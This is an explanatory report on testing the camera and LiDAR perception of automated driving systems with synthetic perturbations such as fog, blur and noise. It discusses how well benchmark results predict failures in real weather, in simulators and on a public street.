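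If the trial instead showed that people can no longer see the pedestrian at 120 metres, the ODD would include fog in which the image doesn't contain enough information to detect the pedestrian. Making the network more robust wouldn't solve that, so the manufacturer would have to add another sensor, raise the visibility limit or make the car slow down.

Slowing down lets the car handle thicker fog because it can stop in a shorter distance, and a pedestrian's contrast depends on her distance divided by the visibility. On a slippery wet road, the car needs about 54 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so detecting someone at 50 metres is slightly too late. From 30 km/h it needs about 23 metres, so detecting her at 25 metres is enough. A pedestrian 25 metres away in 50-metre visibility keeps 22% of her contrast, the same as one 50 metres away in 100-metre visibility, and she looks twice as tall. The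 ODD could therefore set a lower minimum visibility for 30 km/h than for 50 km/h.

These limits apply to daytime. At night, the car's headlights light up the fog in front of the camera. The simple contrast formula leaves out this effect, so the tester would need a different simulation and a second trial with people.

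## Do the chosen perturbations predict performance in real conditions?

The tester at the crossing now has a list of perturbations and a range of severities for each. Before relying on the results, she needs to know whether the list is good. She can judge it in at least five ways, but a poor list can do well on any of them.

| Measure | What the tester looks at | How a poor list can do well |
|---|---|---|
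| Coverage | The share of a checklist or grid that the tests include | The checklist omits the same conditions |
| Failures found | How often the system fails | Many failures have one cause, or come from impossible images |
| Agreement among experts | How many conditions several experts name separately | The experts share blind spots |
| Lack of redundancy | How little the perturbations duplicate each other | They are all different and all irrelevant |
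| Prediction | How closely the results match results on real data | The real data come from conditions the system won't meet |

A car manufacturer cares most about whether test results predict how its car will behave in real fog. Redundancy also matters because duplicate perturbations waste testing time and distort averages.

### The overlapping score

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, propose a measure of redundancy. Two perturbations overlap if training a network on one also makes it more robust to the other. For perturbations *c*₁ and *c*₂, the method is:

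1. Train three copies of a network. One sees only clean images, one (*m*₁) sees *c*₁ on half of its training images, and one (*m*₂) sees *c*₂ on half of them.
2. Measure each network's accuracy on clean test images, on images with *c*₁ and on images with *c*₂.
3. For each network and perturbation, divide the accuracy on altered images by the accuracy on clean ones. This gives the robustness score *R*.
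4. Combine the scores, where "std" is the network trained only on clean images:

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction compares the protection a network gets from training on the other perturbation with the protection it gets from training on the perturbation itself. Here is an example with invented accuracies:

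| Training images | Clean test | Defocus blur | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| Half with defocus blur | 80% | 72% | 60% |
| Half with motion blur | 80% | 64% | 72% |

On motion blur, the clean-trained network has a robustness score of 48/80 = 0.60. Training on defocus blur raises this to 0.75, and training on motion blur itself raises it to 0.90, so the first fraction is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. On defocus blur, the clean-trained network scores 0.50. Training on motion blur raises this to 0.80, and training on defocus blur itself raises it to 0.90, so the second fraction is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The overlapping score is the average of the two fractions, about 0.63. A score of 1 would mean that the two blurs are interchangeable for training, and a score of 0 would mean that training on either one doesn't help with the other.

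The score can be unreliable for mild perturbations. Suppose a network trained on clean images keeps 97% of its accuracy on brighter images, and one trained on brighter images keeps 98%. The denominator is then one percentage point, so a random one-point difference between training runs could move the fraction from 0 to 1.

Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C's fifteen perturbations, using two types of network, and got very similar results with both. Training the 30 networks took two weeks on one graphics card. The noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, overlapped considerably.

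Eight of ImageNet-C's fifteen perturbations (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) damage texture, so a network can improve its average a lot by coping with that kind of damage. ANT, a network trained to resist noise, had an error score of 60 on those eight, compared with 81 for a standard ResNet-50, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. On the other seven, ANT scored 68 and the ResNet-50 scored 73.

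Laugros and colleagues also found that two perturbations overlapped with none of the fifteen. One was a plain border around the image, and the other was a plain square covering about 5% to 29% of it. ANT did worse than the standard ResNet-50 on both. On the square, its error score was 71, compared with 63 for the ResNet-50. The square is a crude version of a patch of dirt on a windscreen, so a team that picked ANT for its ImageNet-C score could have chosen a network that performs worse when there is dirt on the windscreen.

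They suggest adding a perturbation to a list only if it doesn't overlap with any already there. This rule would exclude duplicates, but it could also exclude one of two blurs that have different causes on a real camera. It could also admit a plain border that is new to the list but may never appear in the camera's images. The tester should therefore check relevance first and use overlap to choose between relevant candidates.

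### Forty perturbations in six categories

In a follow-up, *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), Laugros, Caplier and Ospici used the overlapping score to sort 40 candidate perturbations. They listed each candidate's scores with all 40 candidates, then used k-means clustering to group candidates with similar lists. They increased the number of groups until the lists within a group had an average correlation above 0.5, which happened at six groups.

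Five of the six groups have an obvious theme: spatial transformations, blurs, changes in lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture, which the researchers expect would split up if more candidates were added. The number of groups depends on the candidates and on the 0.5 threshold.

They then checked the groups on 21 image classifiers, 15 of which were specially trained or designed for robustness. For each pair of perturbations, they correlated the accuracy drops across the 21 classifiers. The average correlation was 0.67 for pairs in the same group and 0.10 for pairs in different groups. A classifier that loses a lot of accuracy under one type of blur therefore tends to lose a lot under others, but its result on blur is a poor predictor of its result on colour changes.

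A correlation of 0.67 still leaves more than half of the variation between classifiers unexplained (1 − 0.67² = 0.55). A tester who keeps one blur and drops the rest would save time but might miss a weakness.

### Do balanced lists predict better?

Next, Laugros and colleagues tested whether the categories help in choosing a list of perturbations. They drew 1,000 random lists for each combination of category count and perturbations per category. For each list, they calculated the 21 classifiers' average accuracy drops and correlated these with the drops on five collections of real images.

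| List | Perturbations | Mean correlation with real images |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories, three from each | 6 | 0.668 |
| Three categories, two from each | 6 | 0.694 |
| Six categories, one from each | 6 | 0.716 |
| Four categories, three from each | 12 | 0.720 |
| Six categories, two from each | 12 | 0.740 |
| Six categories, three from each | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 |

ImageNet-P, the companion set of subtler changes, averaged 0.650, although it is scored by flip rate rather than accuracy drop. Among lists of the same length, those covering more categories predicted better, and longer lists did better still. On average, six perturbations from six categories predicted slightly better than ImageNet-C's fifteen.

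To test whether balance between categories matters, the researchers took lists with two perturbations from each category and swapped up to five of them. The mean correlation fell from 0.740 for the balanced lists to 0.680 for the most lopsided ones, which had seven perturbations from one category and one from each of the others. Milder imbalance mattered less. Lists with four from one category, three from another, two from a third and one from each of the rest still averaged 0.729.

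The averages hide an important exception:

| Real images | Balanced lists of 18 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2: new photographs collected like the originals | 0.785 | 0.857 | 0.920 |
| ObjectNet: objects with unusual angles and backgrounds | 0.796 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| ImageNet-A: photographs chosen because networks misclassified them | 0.729 | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| ImageNet-R: paintings, sculptures and other artworks | 0.707 | 0.565 | 0.437 |
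| ImageNet-Sketch: drawings | 0.725 | 0.641 | 0.511 |

Both older sets predicted results on ImageNet-V2 better than the balanced lists did, and results on ObjectNet slightly better. Laugros and colleagues have no explanation for the ImageNet-V2 result. The balanced lists have a higher average because of the other three collections, two of which consist of artworks or drawings. A manufacturer of car cameras, which film real streets, has little reason to care about those two. None of the five collections was made to test bad weather.

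The differences are also small for an experiment with 21 classifiers. A correlation of 0.75 from a sample that size has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89. The researchers' significance tests show that the correlations are above zero, but not that one list's correlation is higher than another's.

ImageNet-Syn2Nat is a ready-made list of 18 perturbations, three from each category. It was chosen from the paper's random lists because it had the least overlap between perturbations in the same category. Its mean correlation is also 0.748. Its perturbations are generic, though, and giving spatial transformations a sixth of the weight makes little sense for a camera that is fixed in place. The tester could instead sort the perturbations relevant to her system into categories, then average within each category before averaging across them.

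### Two studies that seem to disagree

The weak link that Taori and colleagues found between synthetic and natural robustness seems to conflict with a more recent study. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) concludes that they are, and says that "we do not need to go into the wild" to photograph real-world corruptions.

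Taori and colleagues started from the observation that classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs also tend to do well on altered or unfamiliar ones. They wanted to remove this effect. Using 78 standard classifiers, they fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on a natural test set from accuracy on the original one. A model's effective robustness is how far it lands above the curve:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

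For example, a ResNet-50 trained with the image-altering methods DeepAugment and AugMix averaged 58% accuracy on perturbed images, compared with 42% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On the new photographs in ImageNet-V2, the first model was 0.1 points below the curve and the ordinary one was 0.8 points below. The training thus added almost 17 points on perturbed images but, relative to the curve, less than one point on new photographs.

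Agnihotri and colleagues studied segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. They applied ImageNet-C's fifteen perturbations to Cityscapes images and compared the models' scores on these images with their scores on ACDC, a collection of real street scenes at night and in rain, snow and fog. The score was mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, such as "person", it divides the area that both the model and the correct labels assign to the class by the area that either assigns to it, then averages over the classes.

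| | Taori and colleagues | Agnihotri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Classifying photographs | Labelling every pixel of a street scene |
| Models | 204, including 86 with a robustness intervention | 26 combinations of architecture and feature extractor |
| Severity | Average of five levels | Level 3 only |
| Real images | New photographs, unusual scenes, video frames | Night, rain, snow and fog |
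| Adjusted for performance on clean images? | Yes | No |
| Correlation | 0.24 (ImageNet-V2), −0.01 (ObjectNet), 0.61 and 0.52 (video frames) | 0.76 |

### Why the results differ

On ImageNet-V2, Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 for ImageNet-C, while Taori and colleagues found 0.24 for a similar set of perturbations. The task and the real images were the same, so the difference has to come mainly from the choice of models and how robustness was measured. The adjustment for clean accuracy probably accounts for much of it.

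Laugros and colleagues used plain accuracy drops and report checking that their models had comparable clean accuracy. But the models included a ResNet-18 and a large network pre-trained on Instagram photographs, and Taori and colleagues list the clean accuracy of networks of these types as 70% and 84%. The ResNet-18 loses 35 points on perturbed images, and the Instagram network loses 21. More accurate classifiers also tend to lose less on ImageNet-V2, so the drops on perturbed images and ImageNet-V2 can be correlated even if the perturbations don't measure anything specific to new photographs.

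In a similar case, earlier research had found correlations near 0.95 between robustness to colour changes and robustness across video frames. Taori and colleagues found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5 after their adjustment, although differences in how the two teams prepared the videos may have contributed to the drop.

The ACDC result could have the same weakness. The models range from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023), and a newer model may be better at labelling streets in any weather. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same university group, reports a strong positive correlation between performance on clean images and robustness to perturbations, for both segmentation and object detection.

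How much of the 0.76 would survive an adjustment depends on two correlations that Agnihotri and colleagues don't report: the correlation of clean performance with performance on perturbed images, and its correlation with performance on ACDC. If both equal *q*, the correlation that remains after removing the effect of clean performance is

$$\frac{0.76 - q^2}{1 - q^2}$$

With *q* = 0.6, this gives 0.63, so the perturbations would still be informative. The value falls to 0.33 with *q* = 0.8 and to 0.14 with *q* = 0.85, at which point a tester could learn nearly as much by comparing the models on clean images alone.

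Perturbations probably also predict real performance better when they resemble the real change. ACDC contains snow and fog, which are also on the list of perturbations, and its streets resemble those in Cityscapes. ObjectNet changes the angle and background of objects, which fog and blur don't imitate. Even after the adjustment, Taori and colleagues found their highest correlations on video frames, which often contain blur and compression.

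The match has to be close, however, as the results for individual conditions show:

| Perturbation | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The low figure for night is unsurprising, since ImageNet-C's brightness perturbation makes images lighter. The fog result is more worrying, because frost, which overlays a photograph of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. The gap could partly be chance, since with about 26 models the 95% interval for fog runs from about −0.05 to 0.65. Another possible reason is that ImageNet-C's fog, unlike real fog, doesn't hide distant objects more than near ones. Agnihotri and colleagues leave depth-aware perturbations to future work.

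Many of the models that Taori and colleagues compared had been trained to resist perturbations or attacks. Such training can raise a model's score on perturbed images without making it better at anything else, which weakens the correlation between that score and performance in real conditions. The effect varies with the training method. On artworks, the correlation was 0.35 overall but 0.76 among models with robustness interventions other than adversarial training.

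The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the task. A useful next step would be to apply the adjustment for clean performance to the ACDC results. Until then, the evidence supports using perturbations to compare models in similar real conditions, especially snow, but it doesn't justify giving up real recordings. The evidence is even weaker for pedestrian detectors, because the detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* contains no real bad weather.

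### Models trained on web-scale data

Most of these classifiers learned from ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Foundation models learn from billions of web images, including blurry, noisy and heavily compressed ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer measures how such models handle unfamiliar images. They tested 58 vision models on versions of ImageNet-C and their own benchmark that use 16 broad object categories. Scores on ImageNet-C levelled off, while scores on the new benchmark varied widely. When models all score about the same, small random differences can decide their ranking, which makes it a poor predictor of performance in real conditions.

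LAION-C uses six deliberately artificial distortions, such as rebuilding an image from tiny pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. These are useful for studying how models generalise, but most would fail the first test of relevance for a car. A detector that works in fog benefits pedestrians even if it works only because it was trained on a million foggy photographs, and the manufacturer only needs to know that it works.

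The relationship between clean accuracy and robustness may also differ in newer models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the two were only weakly correlated on the MMRobust-Bench benchmark in models that process both images and text. If so, clean accuracy would explain less of any link between synthetic and real performance.

*Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) offers a little evidence that gains on synthetic perturbations can carry over to natural images. It presents a method for adapting CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to new conditions while it runs. The researchers tested the method on synthetic perturbations and on four natural collections, where it beat the strongest rival by 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points. But one successful method doesn't establish a correlation, and neither this study nor *LAION-C* repeats the comparison by Taori and colleagues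 across a large set of foundation models.

### One model and one street

All of these correlations compare many models, while the tester at the crossing has one detector. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show how well it performs in real fog. Suppose four detectors find 90, 85, 80 and 75% of pedestrians in simulated fog, and 70, 65, 60 and 55% in real fog. The correlation is 1, and the best detector in simulation is also the best in real fog. But if the manufacturer requires 80%, three of the four would pass in simulation and none would meet the requirement in real fog.

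A correlation of 0.76 also leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single detector. If detectors' real results have a standard deviation of 10 points, predicting them from simulated results reduces the typical error to 10 × √(1 − 0.76²), or about 6.5 points. A detector could still do 10 points better or worse than predicted.

Rankings can also change with severity, both on CNS-Bench and under ImageNet-C's contrast change, which Dünkel and colleagues applied at seven levels. A ranking based on level 3 alone may therefore not hold in thicker fog.

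A correlation also doesn't guarantee that fixing a weakness in simulation will fix it on the road. Taori and colleagues describe a network trained on images with altered colour saturation. It lost only 1% of accuracy when saturation changed, compared with 12% for an ordinary network, but across video frames it lost 18%, compared with 19% for the ordinary network. Training on simulated changes can work, though. Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of generated and ordinary images, and its performance on a real shifted dataset improved. The tester would need to check which of these cases applies to her detector.

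She can do that by comparing conditions instead of models. She could record the crossing on foggy mornings, measure the visibility, and simulate the same visibility on frames from clear days, with pedestrians at similar distances. If the detector finds 81% of 200 pedestrians in real fog, the margin of error is about 5 points, assuming the 200 are independent. A simulated result of 84% would be consistent with that, but 95% would mean the simulation was too easy.

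Labelling the recordings takes time, so it may help to label the hardest ones first. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) measures how well signals that need no labels, such as a model's confidence, track accuracy across perturbed and natural test sets. A drop in confidence on one morning's recordings could be a reason to label those first, although a detector can also be confident when it is wrong.

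If simulated and real results agree at visibilities of 300 and 100 metres, she can reasonably use the simulation at 150 metres, where she has no recordings. Using it at 60 metres or at night would be riskier, because both are outside the range of conditions she has checked.

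## Do perturbations that degrade the model also make the whole system fail?

Most of the tests described so far score a perception model on its own. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares this model-level testing to unit testing in ordinary software. In system-level testing, the model runs inside the complete machine as it operates, and a failure is something the machine does, such as driving off the road. Many studies use only model-level testing. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that earlier work applied realistic sensor problems to perception software without assessing how the resulting errors affected the rest of the car.

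### How errors disappear or build up

Suppose a car approaches the crossing at 50 km/h. It covers the last 50 metres in 3.6 seconds, while its camera records 108 frames. In fog, the detector misses the pedestrian in 65 of them, or 60%. Driving systems commonly include a tracker, software that follows each object from frame to frame and keeps a record of it when the detector briefly loses it. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) uses one that deletes an object after a second without a detection. The detector's score is the same whether the 65 misses are scattered or consecutive. If they are scattered, this tracker keeps its record of the pedestrian and the car can brake as usual. If they are consecutive, the tracker deletes the pedestrian after the first second, and the car travels another 16 metres with no record of her.

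Errors can also build up, because the way a car steers determines what its camera records next. If a car with 2.7 metres between its axles drives along a straight road at 20 km/h with its front wheels pointing 1° too far to the left, it is 10 cm off course after one second, 40 cm after two and 1.6 metres after four. If the error instead alternates between 1° left and 1° right from frame to frame, the car hardly leaves its line, even though the average size of the error is the same. In a recording, the network's steering has no effect on the next frame, which always comes from wherever the human driver was. On the road, the network has to recover from its own mistakes, often from positions that are rare in its training data.

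In one simulated scenario from *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a steering network was wrong by less than 1° on every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. The researchers ran two networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, through 50 scenarios. Each network had an acceptable average error, below 2.5°, on the images from 26 of them. When driving, Autumn stayed within about a metre of the centre in only four of those 26 scenarios, and Chauffeur in nine. Neither drove acceptably in any of the 24 scenarios where its average error was too large, although this is weak evidence for Autumn, which drove acceptably in only four of the 50. A follow-up by Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), also found that large errors on images always led to severe safety violations.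 In these studies, large errors on images reliably predicted unsafe driving, but small errors were little assurance that the car would drive safely.

The gap persists in much newer systems. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading end-to-end models, which go from sensor data to a driving plan without separate perception and planning modules. When four of them planned turns from recorded frames, 86 to 95% of the plans succeeded. When all six drove through turns in photorealistic simulators, they passed 36% on average, even though the passing rules were more lenient. The researchers then changed the car's position or direction at the entrance to a junction. Rotating it by 4° made three models fail 18 to 32% of the turns they had otherwise passed, but only when it pointed to one particular side. Moving it sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. On straight roads,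 most of the models steered back after drifting. The effect of a small error therefore depends on where it happens, so a perturbation tested only on straight roads could look safer than it is.

Systems with separate perception and planning modules can also fail after small errors. Sadeghi and colleagues tuned their simulated system until 100 random samples of a detector's typical errors caused no collisions in any of five scenarios. They then searched for errors that would cause a collision while keeping the detection score as high as possible. In a left turn across traffic, one missed detection out of 390 and position errors averaging 6 cm caused a collision, with a detection score of 0.98 out of 1. The researchers also tried a score that penalises long runs of misses, since a tracker usually removes short ones, and still found collisions with high scores. But small random changes to the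 errors often prevented the collision. The results show that a system can crash despite a high detection score, but not how often this would happen.

### Thirty-eight perturbations from the literature

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) compare the perturbations that researchers already use. They searched two databases and found 2,943 papers, which they ranked by citations and date. They read down the list until ten papers in a row added nothing new. This produced 38 kinds of perturbation from 20 sources.

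They rejected five kinds of perturbation, including rotation and artistic style transfer, because these could hide the road or make the scene unrealistic. They also dropped zoom blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds per image, and a simulator running at 30 frames a second allows only 33.3. After these exclusions, 32 kinds remained.

At the model level, they tested SegFormer, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. At the system level, they tested DAVE-2, a small network that steers and controls speed, in two simulators called Udacity and Donkey Car. Each perturbation had five severities, and DAVE-2 drove ten roads at each. These are some of the results:

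| Perturbation | SegFormer's overlap with the correct labels | Roads completed in Udacity | Roads completed in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Impulse noise was one of the two most harmful perturbations for SegFormer but barely affected driving. Snow showed the opposite pattern, at least in Udacity. SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks with different tasks, so these results don't cleanly compare model-level and system-level testing. The two simulators also used separately trained versions of DAVE-2 and moved the car differently.

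Lambertenghi and colleagues report that every category of perturbation exposed failures. In the driving tests, zigzag lines were the only individual perturbation that caused no failures in either simulator. Since nearly all of them caused failures at some severity, a failure alone is weak evidence that a perturbation should be a priority. A tester would also need to know how often it causes failures at severities that occur in use, and how often the system fails without it. The ranking also depends on the system. False colours were far more harmful than changed contrast in Udacity, but the order was reversed in Donkey Car.

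### PerturbationDrive

The software from this benchmark became PerturbationDrive, the tool that Leonhard and colleagues extended in 2026. They inspected each perturbation by hand and kept in the default set those that still produced valid driving scenes. To set the severity cap mentioned earlier, three people worked separately and then agreed on a limit. The tool has five equal steps below that limit. This check helps ensure that a correct answer exists, but it doesn't establish that the condition can occur, and the library still includes false colours and zigzag lines.

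The newer version can make a perturbation persist over time. For example, simulated raindrops stick to the lens and slide down it from one frame to the next. A real drop can cover the same part of the road for several seconds, but if the software drew new drops at random in each frame, the errors might alternate and cancel out, as in the steering example.

In a simulator, PerturbationDrive can raise a perturbation's severity step by step until the car fails. The lowest severity that causes a failure is more useful for ranking perturbations than knowing only whether the car failed, provided the steps are comparable between perturbations. The tool can also search for harmful combinations of perturbation, severity and road. This search requires a ranking of the perturbations by strength, which came from 2,450 simulated scenarios (49 perturbations at five severities on ten roads). The ranking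 is based on only one driving system, DAVE-2, so a team using a different system should probably make its own.

### From a recording to a real street

In July 2026, *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) applied the approach on a public street with a full-size Volkswagen Passat. It tested two driving systems with 72 perturbations, 41 for cameras and 31 for LiDAR. One system was a network based on DAVE-2 that turned camera images into steering commands. The other grouped nearby LiDAR points into objects, planned a path around them and followed it.

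The street was 450 metres long, with three curves, no lane markings, and parked cars that partly blocked the lane. The tests had three stages:

1. The team applied every perturbation to a 128-second recording of the street, with 3,840 images and 640 LiDAR scans, and measured how far each system's output changed.
2. They replayed sensor data on the car's own computers and timed each perturbation. The limit was 33 milliseconds for an image and 200 for a LiDAR scan.
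3. They altered the live sensor data while the car drove parts of the street at 20 km/h. They began at the highest severity and reduced it after each failure.

The third stage took 119 runs. For the camera system, results on the recording only partly predicted what happened on the street. The error in the next table is the typical change in the steering command across all severities, in degrees at the steering wheel, calculated from the study's mean squared errors.

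| Camera perturbation | Error on the recording | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes on the lens | 93° | Steering too erratic to start, except at the lowest severity |
| Raindrops on the lens | 51° | Completed at the highest severity |
| Histogram equalisation (stretched contrast) | 46° | Completed at the highest severity |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27° | Turned too sharply at the three highest severities |
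| Pixelation | 18° | Turned too sharply at the highest severity, 72% of the way along |
| High-pass filter (exaggerates fine detail) | 18° | Collided at the highest severity, 96% of the way along |

An error of 18° at the steering wheel turns the front wheels of a typical car by little more than 1°. Yet two of the perturbations with errors that small led to failures, while raindrops, with nearly three times the error, did not. The raindrop result contradicts the simulator studies, in which large errors always led to failure. With histogram equalisation, the car completed the route, but its steering was less steady than in the completed runs with any other camera perturbation.

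### How well did the recording predict failures?

Across combinations of camera perturbation and severity, the correlation between error on the recording and failure on the street was 0.56. None of the five combinations with the largest errors was among the five with the highest failure rates, but the top five by failure rate was a largely arbitrary choice. The 119 runs were only enough to test most combinations once on the street, so each failure rate was usually 0% or 100%, and dozens of combinations tied for first place.

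The individual results suggest that the recording was useful for finding the worst perturbations. Of the 36 perturbations that the team drove with, six had a mean squared error above 1 (a typical error of more than 57°), and all six caused failures. Nine of the other 30 also caused failures, so a tester who tested only the worst six on the street would have missed nine of the 15 perturbations that made the car fail.

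The LiDAR results followed a different pattern. On the recording, most perturbations steadily reduced detections as severity rose, but the effect was often small, and 14 of the 31 reduced detections by 10% or less on average. On the street, however, 16 of the 20 perturbations tested caused a failure, usually a collision, and six did so at every severity. Scattered false points left 96% of detections intact but caused failures at all three severities. Randomly thinning the scan removed about a quarter of detections, yet the car still completed the route at the highest severity. The correlation between lost detections and failures was only 0.40.

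Flickering detections may explain some of this. During the drives, nearby vehicles briefly disappeared from the system's output, which could have prevented the planner from settling on a path. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) describes a similar problem in end-to-end systems, where plans that change from moment to moment can make the controls unstable. Lambertenghi and colleagues also measured how often the system detected vehicles within 5 metres, and the lowest average was 94%. But they reported this only for runs without a failure, so the measurements can't confirm what caused the failures.

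The study covers one car on one street. The steering network has only eight main layers and was trained on 150 drives along that street, and the LiDAR system finds objects without a trained detector. Neither system had to stop for pedestrians. The failure rates may not apply to a production car, whose multiple sensors and better tracker might tolerate errors that made this one fail. The main finding, that tests on the recording only partly predicted results on the street, is more likely to apply because it agrees with results from simulators and newer models.

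### Too slow or too dangerous to test

Testers can use a perturbation on a moving car only if the computer can apply it fast enough. In this study, adding fog to a camera image took 288 milliseconds. At 20 km/h, the car would travel 1.6 metres before the network received the foggy image, so a failure might be due to the delay rather than the fog. The team excluded five camera perturbations for this reason, including fog and rain, which the crossing camera has to handle.

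LiDAR was worse, with 11 of the 31 perturbations over the limit. Two detailed simulations of snow took 22 and 36 seconds per scan. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore wrote simpler versions of snow, rain and fog, which took under 2 milliseconds on average. These remove more of the distant points. A point *d* metres away survives with probability e^(−αd), where α sets the severity, which is the same form as the earlier formula for contrast in fog. With α = 0.01 per metre, 61% of the points 50 metres away survive. The simple fog hid more objects than either detailed version, which Lambertenghi and colleagues count as being more effective. It could also mean that the simple fog is too strong, which the team could check against LiDAR scans from real fog.

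The test also has to be safe. The study doesn't set out a formal safety rule, but its design limited the danger. The car drove at 20 km/h on a street without junctions or pedestrian crossings. The team didn't start a run if the steering swung too much from frame to frame, so they never saw how the most disruptive perturbations would have affected the drive. Testing the crossing camera by degrading its view and driving towards a real pedestrian would be reckless. A tester could use a dummy on a closed track, and test the combinations that look most dangerous in a simulator.

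### Does training on perturbed data help in real weather?

Another way to judge a set of perturbations is to train a system on them and see whether it performs better in real conditions. Lambertenghi and colleagues added one altered copy of each image to the steering network's training data, roughly doubling it. They then had the original and retrained networks drive the full street three times in each of five conditions.

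| Condition | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 runs completed | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the retrained network completed 12 runs and the original completed one, a difference too large to put down to luck. The team alternated the two networks to keep the comparison fair. The retrained network also stayed slightly closer to the normal path in good conditions. But the original network's mixed results on the wet road show that one run per perturbation can be misleading.

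The earlier benchmark found similar gains in simulated weather. After retraining, DAVE-2 completed 57% of roads in fog, up from 14%, and 78% in rain, up from 42%. SegFormer's overlap with the correct labels in rain rose from 0.385 to 0.650. However, both networks had also trained on new roads or scenes, and both also improved in normal conditions, so the perturbations may not account for all of the gains.

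The street study has a related weakness, because it didn't include a control network with the same amount of extra training on unaltered images. Such a control mattered in Gao and colleagues' *LaWanle* study. Training a model to recover from deviations seemed to improve its turns on one benchmark, but a control trained for equally long without new data showed most of the same gain. Extra training on clean images seems less likely to explain how a network learned to drive with mud on the windscreen, but a control would be needed to rule it out.

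Neither study shows which perturbations helped, because the networks trained on all of them together. To find out, a team could retrain the steering network six times, leaving out a different one of the six groups of camera perturbations each time. Testing these six networks and the one trained on all six groups three times in each of the four difficult conditions would take 84 runs, or about two hours of driving at 20 km/h. Three runs per condition would reveal only large differences. The groups could also overlap, so if leaving out blur made no difference, the network might have learned the same thing from another group.

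A perturbation can also be useful for training without being a relevant test. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that even simple perturbations that looked little like real weather could be useful in training. A network might learn to handle mud by training on images with black rectangles, but a manufacturer would still need to test it with something that resembles mud.
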